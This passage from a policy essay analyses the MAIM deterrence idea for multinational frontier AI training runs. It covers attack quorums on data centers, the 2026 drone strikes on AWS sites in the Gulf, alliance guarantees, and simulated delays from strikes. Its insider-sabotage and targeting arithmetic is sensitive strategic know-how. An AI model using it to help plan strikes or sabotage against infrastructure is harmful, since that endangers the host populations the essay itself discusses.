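Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks could do enough damage. Even an undisturbed training run is unpredictable, so engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck. Splitting the run across states offers little protection against sabotage. If each of nine sites has a 10 percent chance of employing someone a foreign intelligence service could recruit, the chance that at least one does is 61 percent. In a data-parallel run, that person could corrupt the site's updates, and the coordinator would average them into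 every site's copy of the model.

Deterrence works only while the data centers remain vulnerable. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also propose building the largest data centers far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that an attack would kill fewer people and spare data centers that only serve customers.

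Spreading a run over several countries can have the same effect as fortifying it, even if the members only want protection from each other. A defender of MAIM makes this point in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, listing dispersed computing power among the ways to subvert the standoff. The commenter adds that states that value the standoff might agree to keep their chips concentrated.

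### How many sites an attacker must disable

To stop the run, an attacker has to disable as many sites as the halt quorum and allow for some attacks failing. The table below assumes that the attacker launches all its attacks at once and that each has an independent 80 percent chance of disabling its target.

| Sites the run needs | Sites that must fail | Attacks needed for a 90 percent chance of stopping it |
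|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 of 12 (three spares) | 4 | 6 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 of 9 | 9 | 26 |

As with political pressure, a run that needs all nine sites may be easier to stop than one in a single building, because the attacker can pick the site with the weakest defences. Three spare sites triple the number of attacks required, and full copies at every site make the run very hard to stop completely.

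If every site holds a full copy, an attacker may be satisfied with slowing the run. Destroying seven of the nine sites would make the remaining work take four and a half times as long, which might allow enough time for a negotiation or for the attacker to catch up.

Borders affect who suffers the attack and who might retaliate, but not this count. If the run had the same threshold, nine sites in one large country would be just as hard to disable as nine sites in nine countries.

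### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, described it as the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's sites.

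Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three zones that back each other up. According to the AWS incident log (2026), objects hit a data center in one of the UAE zones on the afternoon of March 1, local time, and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators. The main storage service, which AWS had designed to survive the loss of one zone (in effect, a threshold of two out of three), continued to work normally.

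About 17 hours after the first alert, a second zone lost power. Storage requests then failed at high rates, and customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region. Machines already running in the third zone should have been unaffected.

A threshold of two out of three zones is very safe against accidents. If each zone had a 1 percent chance of being down on a given day, independently of the others, two or more would be down on only 0.03 percent of days. But drones aimed at the same company's buildings made the failures far from independent. A training project that chose its spare sites based only on power cuts and equipment failures would likewise underestimate the chance of losing several sites at once.

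The damage also lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. In early March AP described the disruption as localized and limited. According to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, a second zone in Bahrain was down by April and the whole region was offline. On September 15 AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain had exceeded what AWS's backup design there could withstand.

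Most customers had already moved elsewhere by then, using backups where they had them. The zones within an AWS region are at most 100 kilometers apart, so backups inside the region were exposed to the same attacker, while copies in Europe or America were not. For a training run, the equivalent of those distant copies is a checkpoint stored on another continent.

This evidence has limits. The damaged sites provided general cloud services, which are easier to move than a training run that needs tens of thousands of scarce chips in one place. AI data centers are also larger and therefore easier to hit, as Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* points out. Most importantly, Iran was already at war when it attacked. The strikes show that a state can put several data centers out of action for months, but they provide very little evidence about whether a state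 would start a war to stop a training run.

### Hosts that did not choose the race

Markovic reports that Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli military campaign, and that Gulf states with American bases became targets. According to Hindustan Times, Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, far more than it fired at Israel. When the Amazon sites failed, banking apps and company services in the region went down. A country can thus be attacked because of what its partners do, and the harm reaches people who have nothing to do with AI.

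The UAE had at least sought a role in AI. It had persuaded Washington to sell it advanced chips and planned a 5-gigawatt data center complex. Other hosts might have agreed only to provide land and electricity to a foreign company. If that company began a dangerous run, the host would face the missiles despite having had no say in the decision.

An attacker can threaten hosts instead of striking them. Suppose each of nine hosts has a 20 percent chance of giving in to a threat and switching off its site. If the run needs all nine, the chance that the threat stops it is 87 percent. If the run needs only six, four hosts must give in to stop it, and the chance falls to 9 percent. These figures treat the hosts' decisions as independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted by Hindustan Times, compared Gulf data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you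 hit two, you scare the others off."

Some investors reacted similarly. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of the UAE complex, but by September it still hadn't signed a lease. Amazon and Microsoft went ahead with new data centers in Saudi Arabia, and Microsoft continued to build one in Abu Dhabi. UAE officials raised the possibility of putting data centers underground, a kind of fortification that Hendrycks and colleagues hope states will renounce. An attack may therefore lead states to fortify their data centers, making later attacks harder.

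A host that understands these risks would want something in return before the run starts. It could ask for a vote on halting the run, compensation for damage, or air defences at the project's expense. A vote would also help stop dangerous runs, because it would give the host a lawful way to end the danger to its own territory.

### Alliance guarantees

If a host has powerful allies, an attacker must expect to fight them too. Five of the nine founders in the plan for an Intelsat for AGI belong to NATO: the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Japan, South Korea and Australia have defence treaties with the United States. The United States suspended its treaty obligations to the ninth founder, New Zealand, in 1986, but New Zealand still has a defence commitment from Australia.

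If each founder hosted one site and the run needed all nine, an attacker could stop it by striking New Zealand alone. If the run needed only six, the attacker would have to disable four sites, at least three of them in the United States or countries it has promised to defend. How well alliances protect a run therefore depends on how well protected its most exposed hosts are, and on whether there are enough of them to form a halt quorum.

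Allies' promises to defend each other may not lead to a military response. NATO's treaty obliges each member only to take the action "it deems necessary" after an attack on another. Allies might hesitate to go to war over a remote building with few people in it, especially if they shared the attacker's fear of the model. They would also need to know who was responsible, which is often difficult after a cyberattack. But an attacker couldn't count on their hesitation, and even a modest chance of war with the United States would be a strong reason not to strike.

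The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article calls threats of all-out retaliation against sabotage "effective hardening" and considers them plausible but destabilizing. A broad alliance around the data centers would have the same effect, making an attack less likely but any resulting war larger. For example, if it reduced the chance of an attack from 10 to 4 percent but made the war three times as destructive, the expected harm from war would rise by a fifth. The alliance would also be an obstacle for governments that want an outsider to be able to stop a dangerous run.

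### How much time strikes would buy

Nobody has tested how long a campaign against data centers would delay a determined state. A computer simulation published in 2026 gives a rough estimate for the United States and China. It starts from forecasts of each country's stock of AI computing power and of progress in algorithms, removes part of the computing power, and calculates how much later the country would reach a milestone such as superintelligence.

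The simulation covers three levels of attack:

- Minimal strikes hit either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain.
- Medium strikes hit both.
- Maximal strikes destroy 90 percent of existing computing power, and then 90 percent of whatever the country adds each month.

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of current computing power had surprisingly little effect, because new chips would soon replace those destroyed. For example, a hypothetical country has 100 units of computing power and is due to receive 150 more over the next year. If an attacker destroys 90 units, the country is back to 100 in about seven months and has 160 after a year. If the attacker also cuts deliveries by 90 percent, the country has only 25 after a year.

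The longest delay from attacking chip factories was nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking data centers. But attacks on factories worked best early, before the targeted country had installed the chips it needed and before anyone had much evidence of danger. An attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of no more than three years in any scenario, and even that would require hitting several dozen targets on the territory of a nuclear power.

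The defender can also pool its surviving computing power. In the simulation, the government gives 90 percent of it to the leading company, which nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. If the company had 20 percent of the country's computing power before an attack that destroyed three quarters of the total, it would end up with 22.5 percent of the original total, slightly more than it had before. A limited strike could therefore speed up the project it was meant to delay.

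These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that the defender keeps paying for new data centers on the original schedule, although experience in the Gulf suggests that some private investors would hold back. Another is that AI systems speed up research so much that better algorithms soon make up for missing chips. If progress depended more on computing power, strikes would delay it longer.

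The simulation treats each country's computing power as a national stock, so its results don't transfer directly to a multinational run. An attacker that only wants to end one joint run may need to hit far fewer sites than one that wants to hold back a whole country. With a threshold of six out of nine, the attacker must disable four sites instead of several dozen. But the members could start again in their other data centers.

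Pooling the surviving chips would also be harder, because one government can commandeer computing power at home with a single order, while nine would have to agree on how much each contributes and where the run resumes. If they failed to agree, the United States, which has by far the most chips, might continue alone. An outside attack could then lead to the national project that split custody was meant to prevent, unless the checkpoints stayed encrypted and the United States lacked the key shares needed to decrypt them.

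Spreading the data centers does not protect the supply chain. The members would probably buy their chips from the same few factories, so an attacker could slow the project's growth without striking any of its data centers. This would not stop a run that already had its chips.

### Objections to the theory, and a reply

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would behave as MAIM predicts. They argue that nuclear deterrence works because a launch is unmistakable, the victim can see who is responsible, and retaliation is almost certain to succeed. AI development has no equally clear trigger for retaliation, because a rival might advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, and might hide its progress. An attacker also can't be sure that sabotage will work, partly because distributed training makes a project less dependent on particular buildings.

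They also point out that an attacker can be deterred. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Leaders might also fail to recognise the danger in time, or regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison with nuclear retaliation is mistaken. Under MAIM, states sabotage a project before it succeeds, so the attacker doesn't need forces that survive a first strike, and the victim doesn't need to know who attacked. They draw the line at the start of an intelligence recursion and argue that it need not be exact. Similarly, the United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear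 response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time needed at months to years. Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues object that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it no reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state that raced ahead would have to spend money on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else.

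The reply is convincing about attribution and exact lines, but weaker on whether an attack would work and whether the attacker would dare. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the fact that frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. This also holds for each site in a joint run, but an attacker would have to disable several sites, in countries with allies. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect states to become more willing to accept sabotage as the stakes become clear. That may be right for cyberattacks but seems much less certain for missiles.

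A multinational run reduces one of the problems critics raise, because a run with nine hosts is hard to keep secret and outsiders could more easily learn what the project was doing. But it could also be much harder to stop than a national run, so an outside government might know a great deal about a danger and have no acceptable way to end it.

### A stake for the rival

The founders could try to make an attack less attractive to their main rival by giving it a share in the project. This addresses the rival's fear of being dominated but not its fear that the AI will escape human control, since a partner would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else.

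A simple calculation with invented values shows how a partner's incentive to attack differs from an outsider's. Every state loses 100 in a catastrophe. If the run succeeds, a partner gains 20 and an outsider loses 50. An attack would stop the run, but the attacker would lose 30 to retaliation. If the probability of catastrophe is p, an outsider that doesn't attack expects to lose 100p + 50(1 − p). This is at least 50, so it attacks even if the run is perfectly safe. A partner that doesn't attack expects to lose 100p − 20(1 − p), which exceeds 30 only when p is above about 42 percent, so it attacks only then.

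The partner is better off without the run once p exceeds 17 percent, and a halting rule that let it act on this judgement would give it a way to stop the run without a war. Hendrycks and colleagues list such joint off-switches among the measures that would make MAIM more stable. But if the partner is one of nine custodians and a halt requires four, it needs three others to agree. If the other eight were American allies, China would gain very little from its seat.

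A share of the dividends would not protect a state from weapons that its partners developed with the model. A share of the key would be a better safeguard, because the others would need it to use the model. For China to feel safe, the threshold for using the key would probably have to be very high, and the other members would then have to trust China not to use its veto for extortion.

States outside a joint project may see it as a greater threat than a national one. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an international consortium as one way of seeking a monopoly on advanced AI. A project of nine American allies would have more money, chips and military protection than the United States alone, and Beijing would have no obvious reason to find it less threatening.

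Weaker outsiders could be the most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. Encrypted weights and spare sites are meant to prevent both. In the calculation above, an alliance that doubled the cost of an attack to 60 would deter the outsider only if the outsider thought the chance of catastrophe was below 20 percent.

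An outsider that decides to attack has good reason to do so early. It could strike while only two or three of the planned sites existed and the spares were not ready, or it could threaten the chip factories. The founders would therefore be most exposed while they were still building their protection. They could reduce this danger if, before construction began, they offered outsiders inspections and access to the finished model. They could also give outsiders a share of a renewable chip licence, which would let them help stop the run without attacking.
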